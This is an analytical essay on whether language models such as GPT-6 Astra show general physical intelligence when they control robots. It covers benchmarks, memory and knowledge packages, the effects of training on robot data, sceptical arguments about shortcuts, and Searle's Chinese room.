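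In Anthropic's July tests, deleting most of an attempt's history hurt most models' performance only slightly. GPT-6 Astra seems to make better use of such history. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave Astra a memory that keeps moments from the whole attempt instead of only the latest ones. For each moment, it stores the picture before a movement, the commands, a report of what the robot actually did and the picture afterwards. On four RoboDojo tasks, Astra averaged 80 out of 100 with this memory and 73.5 with one that kept only the first moment and the eleven most recent. The researchers tuned the memory on the same four tasks, so the advantage may be smaller on others.

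One of the benchmark's harder tasks is to put a coin into a money box. Three times in one attempt, Astra saw from the camera images that it had failed to keep hold of the coin. It changed the height and overlap of its grip, got a firm hold, and then nudged the coin over the slot a few millimetres at a time. Over 50 attempts it averaged 78 out of 100, while no other method in the comparison reached 19. Astra used what the failed grips had revealed to adjust the last one, which is a modest kind of learning, but the robot loses it when the attempt ends.

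The input can also include someone else's experience, in the form of a demonstration. On ten tasks, one demonstration per task raised Astra's average score from 45.6 to 60.6. The whole gain came from two tasks, building a tower (from 16 to 100) and folding clothes (from 4 to 84). The other eight scores fell slightly on average, and the score for classifying objects dropped from 100 to 71. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration lowered Astra's success rate. A demonstration helps when the model doesn't know how to make a movement, but may distract it otherwise.

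Demonstrations helped more on a physical robot arm. Over three tasks, Astra's average progress rose from 14 out of 100 with no demonstration to 63 with one and 79 with three, though Liu and colleagues ran only five trials of each task per condition. When folding towels, Astra scored 100 with the towel from the demonstrations, 90 with an unfamiliar one and 40 with a larger one, apparently because it followed the recorded movement too closely.

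Space is also limited. The API accepted at most 50 images per request, so demonstrations left less room for the robot's own history. When the team filled 22 of 24 memory slots with pieces of a demonstration and left two for the current attempt, the average on the four tuning tasks fell from 80 to 61. A month of work in a kitchen would not fit in any such memory, so the system would need a way to select what to keep.

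### Knowledge packages and ten times the steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (October 2026), signed by the "Joint Research Team", is the largest study of this kind. The team tested Astra on 12 benchmarks covering arms, robot hands, humanoids and navigation. Before the tests, Astra studied the demonstrations that developers normally use to train robot policies. For most RoboDojo tasks, it had ten demonstrations. Astra decided for itself what to save from them and wrote what the team calls knowledge packages. These contained written guidance, recorded movements, sample images, Python programs, ways to check for success and recover from failure, and notes on where the material came from.

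The team then froze the package. Every test attempt began in a new session with the same files, and nothing carried over from one attempt to the next. Astra therefore relied mostly on people's experience, and the study doesn't show a robot improving from day to day.

The team also let the robot continue an attempt that ran out of steps from where it stopped, with its history intact, up to ten times the normal step limit. The table shows success rates for some of the benchmarks.

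| Benchmark | Normal limit (%) | Up to ten times the steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (two arms) | 27.6 | 81.9 |
| DexJoCo (hands with fingers) | 78.2 | 87.3 |
| Bench2Dex (hands with fingers) | 25.6 | 61.5 |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long (long kitchen tasks) | 82.2 | 98.9 |
| RoboLab (no demonstrations available) | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| LHPR-VLN (long navigation routes) | 21.1 | 28.9 |

On RoboDojo, Astra completed all five attempts at noughts and crosses and all five at the mahjong task, both of which it had failed every time in September. The 81.9 per cent is not comparable with the leaderboard scores, because the other policies had to keep to the normal limit. Under that limit, Astra with its package did slightly worse than the best of the trained policies, which succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts.

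#### Demonstrations or extra steps?

The cleanest measurement of the package's effect comes from SIMPLE, a benchmark for humanoid robots. On four of its tasks, the package alone raised the success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent, with no extra steps.

On RoboDojo, most of the gain came from the extra steps. Averaged over the five categories, Astra succeeded in 15.6 per cent of attempts without demonstrations and 29.7 per cent with them. Allowing ten times as many steps then raised the average to about 83 per cent. The figure of 81.9 per cent is an average over tasks instead of categories. The demonstrations added about 14 points and the extra steps about 54. Some of those 54 points may also depend on having the package, since extra steps added only 12 points on RoboLab, where there was no package.

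The 54 points don't by themselves show learning, because more chances would raise the score even if the model learned nothing. If an attempt succeeds 27.6 per cent of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.724¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent and some tasks are much harder than others, so repetition alone would produce a lower figure. RoboDojo also normally allows only 8 to 76 seconds of movement, so some attempts may have been going well when the limit stopped them. The records of individual attempts are better evidence of learning. According to the team, successful recoveries usually involved a real change of strategy. When folding a pair of glasses, for example, Astra switched to an approach from the side, lifted the glasses slightly to test its grip and then finished the task.

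Combining the package with a trained policy, π0.5, also raised Astra's success rate. Under the normal limit, Astra succeeded in 29.7 per cent of RoboDojo attempts with the package alone, at most 25.8 per cent when it supervised π0.5 without the package, and 54.2 per cent with both. The joint gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because Astra can use what the package contains about good movements to judge π0.5's proposals.

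#### Poor transfer

The packages helped much less with tasks that were not in the demonstrations. RoboDojo's eight open-ended tasks have no demonstrations, so Astra studied 340 demonstrations of the other 34 tasks. It then succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts at the open-ended tasks under the normal limit. Zhang and colleagues had measured 31 per cent on the same tasks without demonstrations. The package gave no visible benefit, but it may not have done any harm, since the harnesses were different and the newer test had only 40 attempts.

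The benchmarks that Astra nearly solved are those where the test closely resembles the demonstrations. In that respect the package behaves like a trained policy, which also does best near its training data. Astra can adapt what it has stored to some extent. In one Bench2Dex task it allowed for a work surface four to five centimetres higher or lower than in the recording, though adjusting a known grip by that much is far from learning how to grip things.

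#### Why retries cost more on real robots

Extra steps can undo progress even in simulation. In one attempt, Astra stored a laptop and hung up a pair of headphones, then went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand. In another, a cup tipped over, and Astra stood it upright and went on pouring but couldn't recover the spilled liquid. Long attempts are also expensive. A RoboDojo attempt under the extended limit averaged 3.6 hours and 39 million tokens, which cost roughly $39 by the team's rule of thumb.

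On physical robots, the team gave up both advantages. It supplied no demonstrations, because they are expensive to collect for each new task, and it limited most trials to an hour rather than a set number of steps. Across eight robots, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 trials that involved moving rigid objects but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug.

Failed attempts wear out hardware and sometimes end the trial. Pressing a gripper into the table can trigger a protective stop that Astra can't reset. Repeated grasping heated one robot's fingers to 62°C, and an overheated torso stopped both attempts to collect flowers. A humanoid spent about 90 per cent of each run waiting for Astra to respond, and one pick-up trial took over an hour, with a person holding the emergency stop throughout.

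Written knowledge still helped. On one pair of robot hands, Astra failed all three grasps without instructions and succeeded in all three when people had written the grasping movements for it. For another robot, Astra wrote a description of the machine itself, using the manufacturer's documents and querying the robot's sensors and controllers without moving it. Every later session started from that description.

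The team also built a simulated flat in which time keeps passing while Astra thinks, and gave Astra no demonstrations. Asked to make breakfast, the robot held the fridge door open with one arm, but the door stood between its other arm and the bacon. It let go of the handle to reach in, and the door swung shut. In another run, the sink overflowed while the robot kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn. In both cases it repeated the same motion with small adjustments. These few episodes are the study's closest parallel to the sticking cupboard door. In them, Astra had no recording to consult and did not work out how an unfamiliar mechanism moved.

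### Notes, recordings and programs between attempts

A robot that keeps its own records comes closer to answering the objection, and what it records matters a great deal. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, He, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Astra drive a two-armed wheeled robot to a lift and press the call button. They gave later sessions different records of one successful simulated attempt.

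| Record of the earlier success | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,025 |
| Astra's written summary | 878 |
| Summary and camera images | 851 |
| Summary, images, commands and joint positions | 321 |

All three trials in each row succeeded, so the study measures speed, not ability. The differences between the first three rows are too small and inconsistent to count as a gain, but the full record cut the time by 68.6 per cent. It contained the exact joint angles that had brought the arm to the panel, and Astra reused them every time. A summary in words is apparently a poor way to remember a movement. Saving the angles in a file was enough to cut the time, so the model's weights did not have to change.

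When the robot started 10 to 100 centimetres from its original position, the record still cut the time by about 60 per cent. A simulated attempt also roughly halved the time on the physical robot, in a different lobby with a different button. But the task was always to press a lift button, so these results show that experience carries over to new positions, not whether it carries over to new kinds of work.

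Without being asked, Astra also wrote a program that made short movements and checked the camera image for the button after each one. He and colleagues tidied it into reusable functions, which shortened the last part of the approach by about 30 per cent. A program has an advantage over notes because the robot can run it without waiting for the model to read anything.

#### Five rounds of practice

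In the November 2026 humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, each model kept only its own notes and code from five practice attempts. Every scored attempt started from a fresh copy of those files, so the model could not learn from one scored attempt to the next.

The scored scenes changed the task as well as the room. The robot had to play a new melody on the piano, solve a new chess problem and put the box on a different shelf. A model that had saved only a list of joint angles would have played the wrong melody. The test is therefore better evidence of reusable knowledge than a package built from ten recordings of the same task.

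GPT-6.2 Astra earned its winning score of 71 out of 100 after practice, so we can't tell from the score how much the practice helped. A model that could already play the piano would score just as well without the files it wrote during practice. To measure the effect, the same model would have to attempt the same scenes once with its files and once without them. The washing-machine task is a little more informative, because every model failed it despite having files from practice. Those files were not enough, although five attempts would also be few for a person learning to use robot hands.

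#### A growing library

*ASPIRE* (2026), from Nvidia and several universities, builds up a collection of skills over many tasks. A language model writes a program to control the robot, runs it, and studies the images and messages from the run to work out what went wrong. If a repair works, the system saves it as a skill. Later attempts can retrieve the skill and add it to the model's input, as TechTalks' *How Nvidia’s ASPIRE framework accelerates robot programming with self-improving AI* (2026) explains. The system also tries several quite different programs at once, so that it doesn't keep refining one bad idea.

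With Claude Opus 5.5 as its language model, the system succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts across all 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks. *ASPIRE* also claims that skills the system discovered in simulation reduced the tokens needed to program a physical robot with a different body and API. That is a weaker result than a higher success rate, but the Joint Research Team's packages mostly lacked transfer to a different body. Skills learned while working let GPT-6 Astra solve a Rubik's Cube with a real two-armed robot.

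The robot in *ASPIRE* can keep learning from experience because its library grows while the language model stays the same. Its performance still depends heavily on the model that reads the library. An earlier version of the system, whose results appear in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, averaged about 61 per cent on LIBERO-PRO, and the developers say that the system improves with the underlying model.

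### Training on robot data

If a robot can learn so much through notes and programs, changing the model's weights matters mainly for the larger claim that experience with a body makes a model more intelligent in general. That claim is true only if training on robot data improves abilities that have nothing to do with robots.

The early evidence shows that general knowledge helps a robot, but not that moving a gripper 130,000 times helps a model reason about anything else. Google reported in 2023 that PaLM-E did better at robot tasks when it trained on web and robot data together. RT-2 also drew on web data to recognize Taylor Swift.

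More recent work has mostly found that robot training damages a model's existing abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) measured this in two small vision-language models, with three and four billion weights. After training on robot data alone, the larger model, Qwen3-VL, fell from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary questions about images did not prevent the loss.

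A model that guessed would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so a score near zero means the trained model had probably stopped giving usable answers. It may still have been able to recognize the objects. *LangForce* (2026) describes a similar theory, called "spurious forgetting", in which robot training overwrites the links between pictures and words. It also describes a second theory, in which controlling a robot and understanding a scene compete for the same network.

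Developers can apparently avoid much of the damage. *Actions as Language* (2025) attributes it to the mismatch between robot data, which are mostly numbers, and the text and images the model first trained on. It therefore expresses the robot's movements in language. The new data then resemble the original data closely enough that light training, which leaves most of the original weights unchanged, is sufficient. In tests that included more than 800 trials on real robots, the model kept its ability to answer questions about images and could follow instructions in several languages. *LangForce* also reports preserving these abilities, by training the model so that its movements depend strongly on the wording of the instruction.

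In these studies, success means that the model is no worse at other things than before. None reports that learning to handle objects made a model better at something like predicting which way a half-full kettle will swing, but they don't rule it out. The *TwinBrainVLA* models are tiny compared with GPT-6.2 Astra, and they learned by copying recorded movements instead of trying things and seeing what happened.

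### The era of experience

Some researchers think that difference is crucial. In 2025 David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, published the essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, summarizes the thesis that AI systems should learn by themselves from their own actions and observations, not only from human data.

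Human data contain what people happened to write down or film, which doesn't include what happens when a particular gripper closes on a particular cup. A robot can find out by closing the gripper. It can also discover methods that no person has demonstrated. In one of the Joint Research Team's trials, the flower Astra was holding blocked its view of the mouth of a vase, so it moved its free arm until the camera on that wrist showed the mouth. People who steer robots can look at the vase themselves, so their demonstrations rarely include such a move.

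Physical Intelligence makes a narrower version of the case. In its experience, a robot trained on demonstrations can easily learn to succeed half of the time, but hardly ever learns to succeed every time. It compares the robot to an apprentice, who needs to watch a teacher, then have mistakes corrected, and then practise alone until the job is second nature. The company has an interest in training policies rather than selling language models, but the results in this field fit its description quite well.

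A defender of fixed weights can answer that practice doesn't have to change the language model. Astra's full record of one successful press of a lift button and ASPIRE's library both came from practice. Notes like these also have advantages over weights. A person can read, correct or delete them, and bad notes can't damage the model's ability to answer questions about pictures. When a skill is too fast or too delicate for notes, a coding agent can train a small policy for it, as the winners of the football task in Wang and colleagues' benchmark did. The experience is then stored in the policy's weights rather than the language model's.

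The weak point of this answer is scale, since the files have so far covered only a few attempts or a set of related tasks. A robot that had worked for a year would have far more records than would fit in the model's input, so it would need to find the right one at the right moment. Someone who has opened thousands of doors relies on a general sense of how doors behave rather than looking up the most similar one. It is not clear that any collection of records amounts to such a sense, or that a language model can form one afresh each time it reads them.

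An experiment could settle much of this. Two copies of the same model would receive the same logs from one robot, first covering a week and later a year. One copy would keep its weights and turn the logs into notes, recordings and programs. The developer would train the other on the logs and give it no files. Both would then work in the same unfamiliar home. As the Joint Research Team proposes for future benchmarks, experience would carry over from one request to the next, and the score would include how quickly the robot becomes competent.

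The first copy should keep up with the trained copy as the logs grow if written notes are enough, but fall behind if Silver and Sutton are right, most of all on tasks such as fitting a filter holder, where people can't put what they know into words. The trained copy should also take tests that involve no robot. A gain on those tests would be the first good evidence that a model learns something general from having a body, while a loss would mean that the training had improved the robot but made the model worse at other tasks.

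## Whether the combination is more than a bag of tricks

By late 2026, robots controlled by language models could press lift buttons, stack disks, paint a picture and tie a knot. A sceptic can still object that each success comes from a separate procedure that works only in situations similar to those it came from. The first section broke that objection into four checks. The best models pass two of them, since they can work in an unfamiliar body and a better model improves many of a robot's abilities at once. They only partly pass the other two, which cover new tasks and the ability to combine skills and recover from errors.

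### The four checks

The combination partly passes the test of new tasks, depending on what is new about them. GPT-6 Astra does well when the instruction is new or when familiar things are arranged in a new way. It succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts at RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, compared with 2 per cent for the leading trained policy. Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua University roboticist who founded a robotics company, gives a small example in 硅谷101's *Agent、机器人与制药，谁先被GPT-6 Astra改写？* (2026). Xu's team split a flower's stem so that it forked, then asked Astra to put the flower in a vase. Astra inferred that the fork was too wide, pinched the halves together and pushed them in.

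It does much worse when a mechanism moves in an unfamiliar way. In the simulated flat, it kept pushing a tap handle that it needed to turn. Earlier models had similar trouble with a pinball game that Anthropic invented, and newer Claude models mostly started no better at it than older ones.

The combination passed the test of controlling a new body. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports trials on physical robots in which one model controlled eight machines, from single arms to a humanoid, without training on any of them. Its success depended more on the task than on the machine. It nearly always picked up and placed rigid objects successfully, folded cloth in two of four attempts on one arm, and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials on a wheeled robot. It never inserted a plug, although it tried on three robots.

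People had to supply some information about each machine, such as its joint limits, the position of its cameras and sometimes where to grip an object, but this is far less work than training a policy. Astra passes the test less convincingly for fingers and legs, because people had to write the finger movements for one pair of robot hands, and the humanoid relied on its manufacturer's walking controller.

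Astra partly passes the test of combining skills and recovering from error. When the Joint Research Team allowed extra steps on RoboDojo, Astra completed about three-quarters of the attempts it had not finished within the normal limit. On a real robot, it changed its plan after knocking aside the bowl it was aiming for. But recovery depends on detecting what has gone wrong, which Astra does unreliably. In one attempt to hang up a mug, it treated the mug as hung because the camera showed the handle overlapping the peg, but the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, Astra reported that all four pieces formed the required rectangle. When the attempt did not end, it kept making adjustments that pulled the pieces apart again.

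Astra also loses track of things outside the current step. While it moved a book to tidy a desk in the simulated flat, the robot's arm knocked other items to the floor and its elbow pushed the monitor out of place. While putting away groceries, it opened the fridge for the milk, then turned to the fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. The sceptic would expect such lapses from a collection of procedures with nothing overseeing the whole job. Another failure is more simply explained by slowness. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it acted about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. A faster model with the same understanding might have turned the burner off in time.

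The combination passes the test of whether a better model improves many abilities. When Astra replaced GPT-5.5 in the same harness, scores rose in all five RoboDojo categories. Smaller upgrades have more mixed effects. Berman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 gained 24 points over Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting a robot dog's incomplete turns, but its score for getting round invisible walls fell from 15 to 3 per cent. Even a broad rise is limited evidence of growth in general ability, because it could also come from a company adding training data for many separate skills.

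### One model for any robot

Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, published *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) four days after Astra's release. Language models already use calculators, search engines and whole computers as tools, and Isola thinks a robot could be another. Most robots now run their own AI, which engineers must work hard to adapt to each type of machine. Isola proposes instead that one model in the cloud control any connected device. The device would need only a software update giving the model access to its sensors and motors, and a car might be as easy to control as a factory arm.

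Isola concedes that robots controlled this way are still much worse than purpose-built systems, that commands arrive slowly, and that the connection could be vulnerable to hackers. The essay's main claim is that ability could spread to many machines quickly, even if no single robot becomes much more capable. If that happens, models will be using robots that nobody has written procedures for, which would weaken the sceptic's case. But a company could also distribute a very large set of procedures over the internet, so fast spread alone wouldn't settle whether the combination is more than a bag of tricks.

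#### Project Fetch

Anthropic has measured one part of what Isola describes, the ability to take control of a machine that nobody has set up for the model. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports an August 2025 experiment in which the company randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into a team of four that could use Claude and a team of four that couldn't. Each team had to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a person steering through the team's own program, and finally with no human steering.

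The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The other team believed some wrong information online, dismissed the easiest way to connect, and needed a hint from the organisers. But it was quicker at some later tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself, though the team with Claude got it to find the ball, walk to it and push it around.

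Two teams on a single day is a tiny sample, and the participants used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow other people.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model in that experiment, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. In June 2026, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated most of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task. The table gives the total time for the four tasks that both human teams had completed, and how much code each wrote. Opus 4.7's time is an average over three trials.

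| | Time for four tasks | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | under 10 minutes | 1,045 |

Opus still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball but pushed with too little control to bring it back. People using a hand controller could do this after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and adjusted the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball automatically, so the robot was capable of the task.

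Ilie and colleagues stress that the progress did not come from "a concerted effort to improve the robotics capabilities" of Claude, and attribute it to general scaling. This is easy to believe for the tasks that Opus completed, because connecting to a camera, decoding sensor data and detecting a ball are mostly programming, which Anthropic was certainly working on. The experiment shows that programming skill carries over to hardware. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar machines, because the robot dog was a Unitree Go2, a commercial model with plenty of documentation online. It also provides little evidence of physical skill, because Opus failed the one task that needed a delicate touch.

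#### The painting

Xu also points to the Golden Gate Bridge painting, which Astra improved from one attempt to the next. Xu thinks Astra can act on its reflections in a way that earlier robot policies and language models could not. Xu attributes this mainly to Astra's understanding of three-dimensional space, which is enough for many tasks where nothing moves by itself.

The researchers Williams interviewed after the painting disagreed about what would follow. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot, which needs some local control in case the internet connection fails. Haoxiang You of Yale said it was "not very useful" yet but had shocked people in the field.

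Shen's objections are about speed and size, and they could be correct even if Astra understood the physical world perfectly. Astra improved at painting a single picture. Xu's inference would be stronger if Astra had then painted a different scene with a different brush in fewer attempts.

### Was there robot data in the training set?

Wang Qian, the founder of the Chinese robotics company X Square Robot, thinks Astra can control a robot arm because it was trained on robot data. *GPT-6能取代具身模型？* (赵, 2026) reports that Wang told a conference in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had been buying large amounts of robot data since early 2025, hiring robotics specialists and collecting more data in small facilities of their own. In his view, a model that already handles text and images can naturally control a robot once it trains on robot data.

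Wang believes more broadly that intelligence resides in the data, which the model distils during training and then draws on in use. On this account, skill in one field doesn't simply transfer to another. Language models became good at programming because companies gave them a lot of code and reliable ways to check it, not because they were good at conversation. Wang adds that progress in programming did not automatically improve the models' mathematics, and that training for one can interfere with the other. Similarly, models that are good at generating video haven't become good at controlling robots.

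Wang's company builds specialised robot models, so it would benefit if investors believed this, and 赵's article cites no evidence for the purchases. Anthropic has described its models differently. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues wrote of "a general-purpose chat model with no robotics training" that could sometimes put a plate on a stove. That contradicts Wang's claim for those Claude models, but they completed at most 5.5 per cent of attempts when they controlled the arm directly. The impressive results came from Astra and its successors, whose training is in dispute.

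Robot data can't be the whole explanation. On RoboDojo, Astra easily beat the policies trained on robot demonstrations when the instructions were open-ended. Wang accepts part of this and told the conference that Astra's results show the value of training robot models on general data too. Across 21 language models, those that were better at programming were also usually better at controlling robots, which counts against the idea that each field needs its own data. However, a company that can afford excellent programming data can probably afford robot data as well.

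If Wang is right about the purchases, the verdict on new tasks is less certain, because some tasks that look new may resemble ones in the training data. Astra could still have more than a bag of tricks, since people also need practice before they can improvise. OpenAI could answer much of the question by training two smaller versions of Astra, one with robot data and one without, and testing both on the same robots.

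### Uneven results

In the September tests, Astra could often push a T-shaped block into place but never completed a game of noughts and crosses. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra played melodies on a toy piano without a mistake but could not get clothes into a washing machine. A person who could do the harder-looking task in each pair could nearly always do the other. The models' rankings also change from task to task. In Wang and colleagues' tests of coding agents, different models failed on partly different tasks, as one would expect if each company had given its model a different set of tricks.

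Astra tends to fail where contact is delicate or keeps changing, even when the objects are familiar. For example, it failed to insert a household plug on every robot that tried. This doesn't fit perfectly with the idea that Astra memorised procedures for particular situations, which would make it fail wherever a situation was unfamiliar. It suggests a shared weakness, perhaps in predicting forces, more than a set of missing procedures. The knowledge packages that Astra made from demonstrations are better evidence for the sceptic, because they helped little with tasks outside those demonstrations.

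Scores also depend on the harness. The Joint Research Team changed only the form of Astra's commands on RoboDojo. Astra succeeded in 9.7 per cent of attempts when it had to give joint angles, 15.6 per cent when it gave gripper positions, and 18.1 per cent when it gave directions and distances. It succeeded in 20.0 per cent when it gave gripper positions and could also choose how many movements to send at once. None of these changes gave Astra information about the tasks. The better interfaces must have let it use knowledge it already had, so a low score may reflect the interface more than the model. But this also makes it hard to say how general the model is, because each score measures the model and its harness together.

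### The patchwork argument

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, makes a more theoretical version of the sceptic's case in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, June 2025). By his definition, a general intelligence should be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food, and he argues that such problems can't all be reduced to manipulating symbols. For example, nobody can sweep a floor with pen and paper, the way two people can play the board game Othello.

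Spiegel next argues that predicting the next word rewards whatever is easiest to learn, and that a collection of shortcuts is usually easier to learn than a model of the world. Researchers trained a network on lists of Othello moves and found that they could work out the position on the board from the network's internal activity, which seemed to show that it had a model of the game. Others then found that the network relied on rules of thumb that don't hold in every game, such as treating one square as empty unless it had appeared in the list before a certain other square.

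Spiegel doesn't think adding pictures and movements solves the problem. Developers often train a separate network for each kind of data and then convert everything into one shared set of numerical codes. Those codes acquire much of their meaning only when other networks turn them back into words, pictures or movements, so what the system has learned about the word "handle" may not match what it has learned about gripping one. The system also learns to copy concepts that people have already worked out, rather than to form its own. Spiegel calls the result a patchwork and predicted that it would not, in the near term, produce a human-level intelligence that could plan movements or reason about what it senses and does.

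#### How the argument has fared

No system has met Spiegel's standard, but Spiegel underestimated how far symbols can go. Astra writes its movements as numbers, and in the Joint Research Team's tests on RoboLab it succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts under the normal step limit, without any demonstrations. That score is moderate, but one would expect complete failure if symbols were useless for physical work. Spiegel's point about symbols may still hold for turning a block in the fingers, though the failure at that task could also be due to a lack of speed or touch.

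ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, is a harder test of the claim about shortcuts than Othello. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Astra wrote down the rules as logical statements, invented a shorthand to keep track of the game, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes a score of 63 per cent without that harness. He has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and was delighted that Astra builds them, but he called their robustness the key question and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

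These results make it hard to argue that Astra has only shortcuts. But the games are pen-and-paper games like Othello, and Spiegel's argument was mainly about floors and dishes. In the simulated flat, Astra didn't work out a rule as simple as "this tap turns".

The mismatch between words and pictures seems to be shrinking. Berman and colleagues replaced the robot's camera images with written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions than with the images, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, so the newer models must have been getting something from the images that the descriptions left out. The link between words and movements is less reliable. On RoboColiseum, Astra gripped a pot at bad angles until the instructions included how to hold it, which is very close to the gap Spiegel describes.

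Spiegel's remedy is to use a single system to perceive text, images and video, and a single system to act, whether by writing, handling objects or walking. Google's RT-2 took a step in this direction in 2023 by writing its movements as text. Astra also uses the same kind of output to reason and to choose a gripper position. Its success may therefore support Spiegel's remedy as much as it undermines the prediction of failure. Outsiders can't tell which because they know little about how Astra works inside, as Marcus complains.

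### Minsky's reply

A defender of these robots can also question whether being a collection of procedures rules out general intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a human mind consists of many simple agents, none intelligent by itself, and that intelligence comes from the way they work together. If Minsky was right, people are also collections of specialised procedures, so finding such procedures inside a robot wouldn't show that it lacks general intelligence.

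Spiegel's essay is compatible with this reply. Spiegel treats human language as a combination of somewhat separate abilities for grammar, literal meaning and context. The essay's conclusion, which Minsky could have agreed with, is that the remaining task is to list the functions an intelligence needs and arrange them into a coherent whole.

Minsky's reply defeats the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that Astra has a mind like ours. A phone full of apps is also a collection of procedures, but it lacks organisation. Nothing in it chooses the right app for an unfamiliar problem, detects when two apps conflict, or writes a new one when none will do. The reply moves the argument from what the robot's abilities consist of to how well they work together.

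By this standard, the robots of 2026 are somewhere in between. Astra often chooses well, as when it kept hold of a disk that π0.5 would have dropped, then let π0.5 finish the job. It can also create new procedures, such as the program that checked for a lift button after each short movement. It is much worse at overseeing a whole job, as the open fridge and the displaced monitor show. People also forget to close fridges, but they rarely need a demonstration to work out how to use a tap.

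### A machine that nobody has seen

Most existing tests can't distinguish broad understanding from very wide training coverage, because a model's training data, which covers much of the internet and perhaps data from robots, may include something similar to almost any task. One way around this is to test the model on a robot built after its training ended, with mechanics that no other robot has.

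The arm might have a wrist that turns whenever the elbow bends, a springy section that keeps swinging after the motors stop, and a hook in place of a gripper. The model would get unlabeled controls and no manual or demonstrations. It would have to open latches and move objects in a room where the fixtures are also new, in a timed attempt with no restarts. It would be cheapest to begin in simulation, where designers could produce hundreds of such machines and nobody could have bought data about them beforehand.

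The test needs comparisons to be informative. The same model should do similar jobs with an ordinary arm, to show how much the strange mechanics hurt its performance. People should also steer the strange arm through the same interface, because if nobody can control it, the model's failure would prove nothing about the model. The designers should make the arm stranger in steps, starting with reversed controls, which Astra coped with in four of eight scenes in September, then adding unusual proportions, and then joints that affect one another.

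A model with wide coverage but little understanding should get worse at each step and start almost from scratch with every new machine. One that understands mechanics should work out what each control does from a few exploratory movements and soon perform almost as well as it does with the ordinary arm. It should also need fewer movements to master a second strange machine than the first, even if the two share no parts. This last measure matters most because a single success could be a lucky match with something in the training data.

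## Whether sensors and a body give a model's words meaning

It would be hard to argue that a robot that mastered one unfamiliar machine after another had only a set of narrow skills. Some philosophers would still deny that it understood anything, including its own notes. If GPT-6 Astra writes that the gripper should take the plate by the rim, they would say that the word "plate" refers to a plate only for the people who read the notes.

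### The Chinese room inside a robot

The classic argument for this view comes from the philosopher John Searle, whose paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) attacked the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man in the story got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could infer that he hadn't eaten it.

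Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese, but he still doesn't understand the language.

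Researchers at Yale answered that a computer would understand if it were inside a robot, with a television camera for seeing and arms and legs for acting. Searle calls this the robot reply, and he responds by imagining the room inside the robot. Some of the incoming Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of the outgoing ones move the arms and legs. The person in the room doesn't know this and goes on matching symbols by their shapes, so the camera gives them more symbols but no way to learn what any of them mean.

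Connecting a language model to a robot puts into practice the robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument. Google's RT-2 turned a camera image into a line of numbers that moved a robot arm towards a Coke can. A clerk with the model's weights on paper and enough time could work out those numbers by hand without ever learning that a can was involved. RT-2 got its weights from training, whereas the person in Searle's room follows written rules, but Searle insists that the details of the program don't affect his argument.

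The argument against the robot reply has two premises:

1. A person could carry out every step of the robot's program, including the steps that handle camera and motor signals, without understanding what the symbols mean.
2. If running the program were enough for understanding, that person would understand them.
3. So running the program is not enough, with or without a camera and motors.

The systems reply, which Searle credits to researchers at Berkeley, holds that the understanding belongs to the whole system, and that the person is only a part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rule book and do all the work in their head, outdoors, and would then contain the whole system but still know no Chinese.

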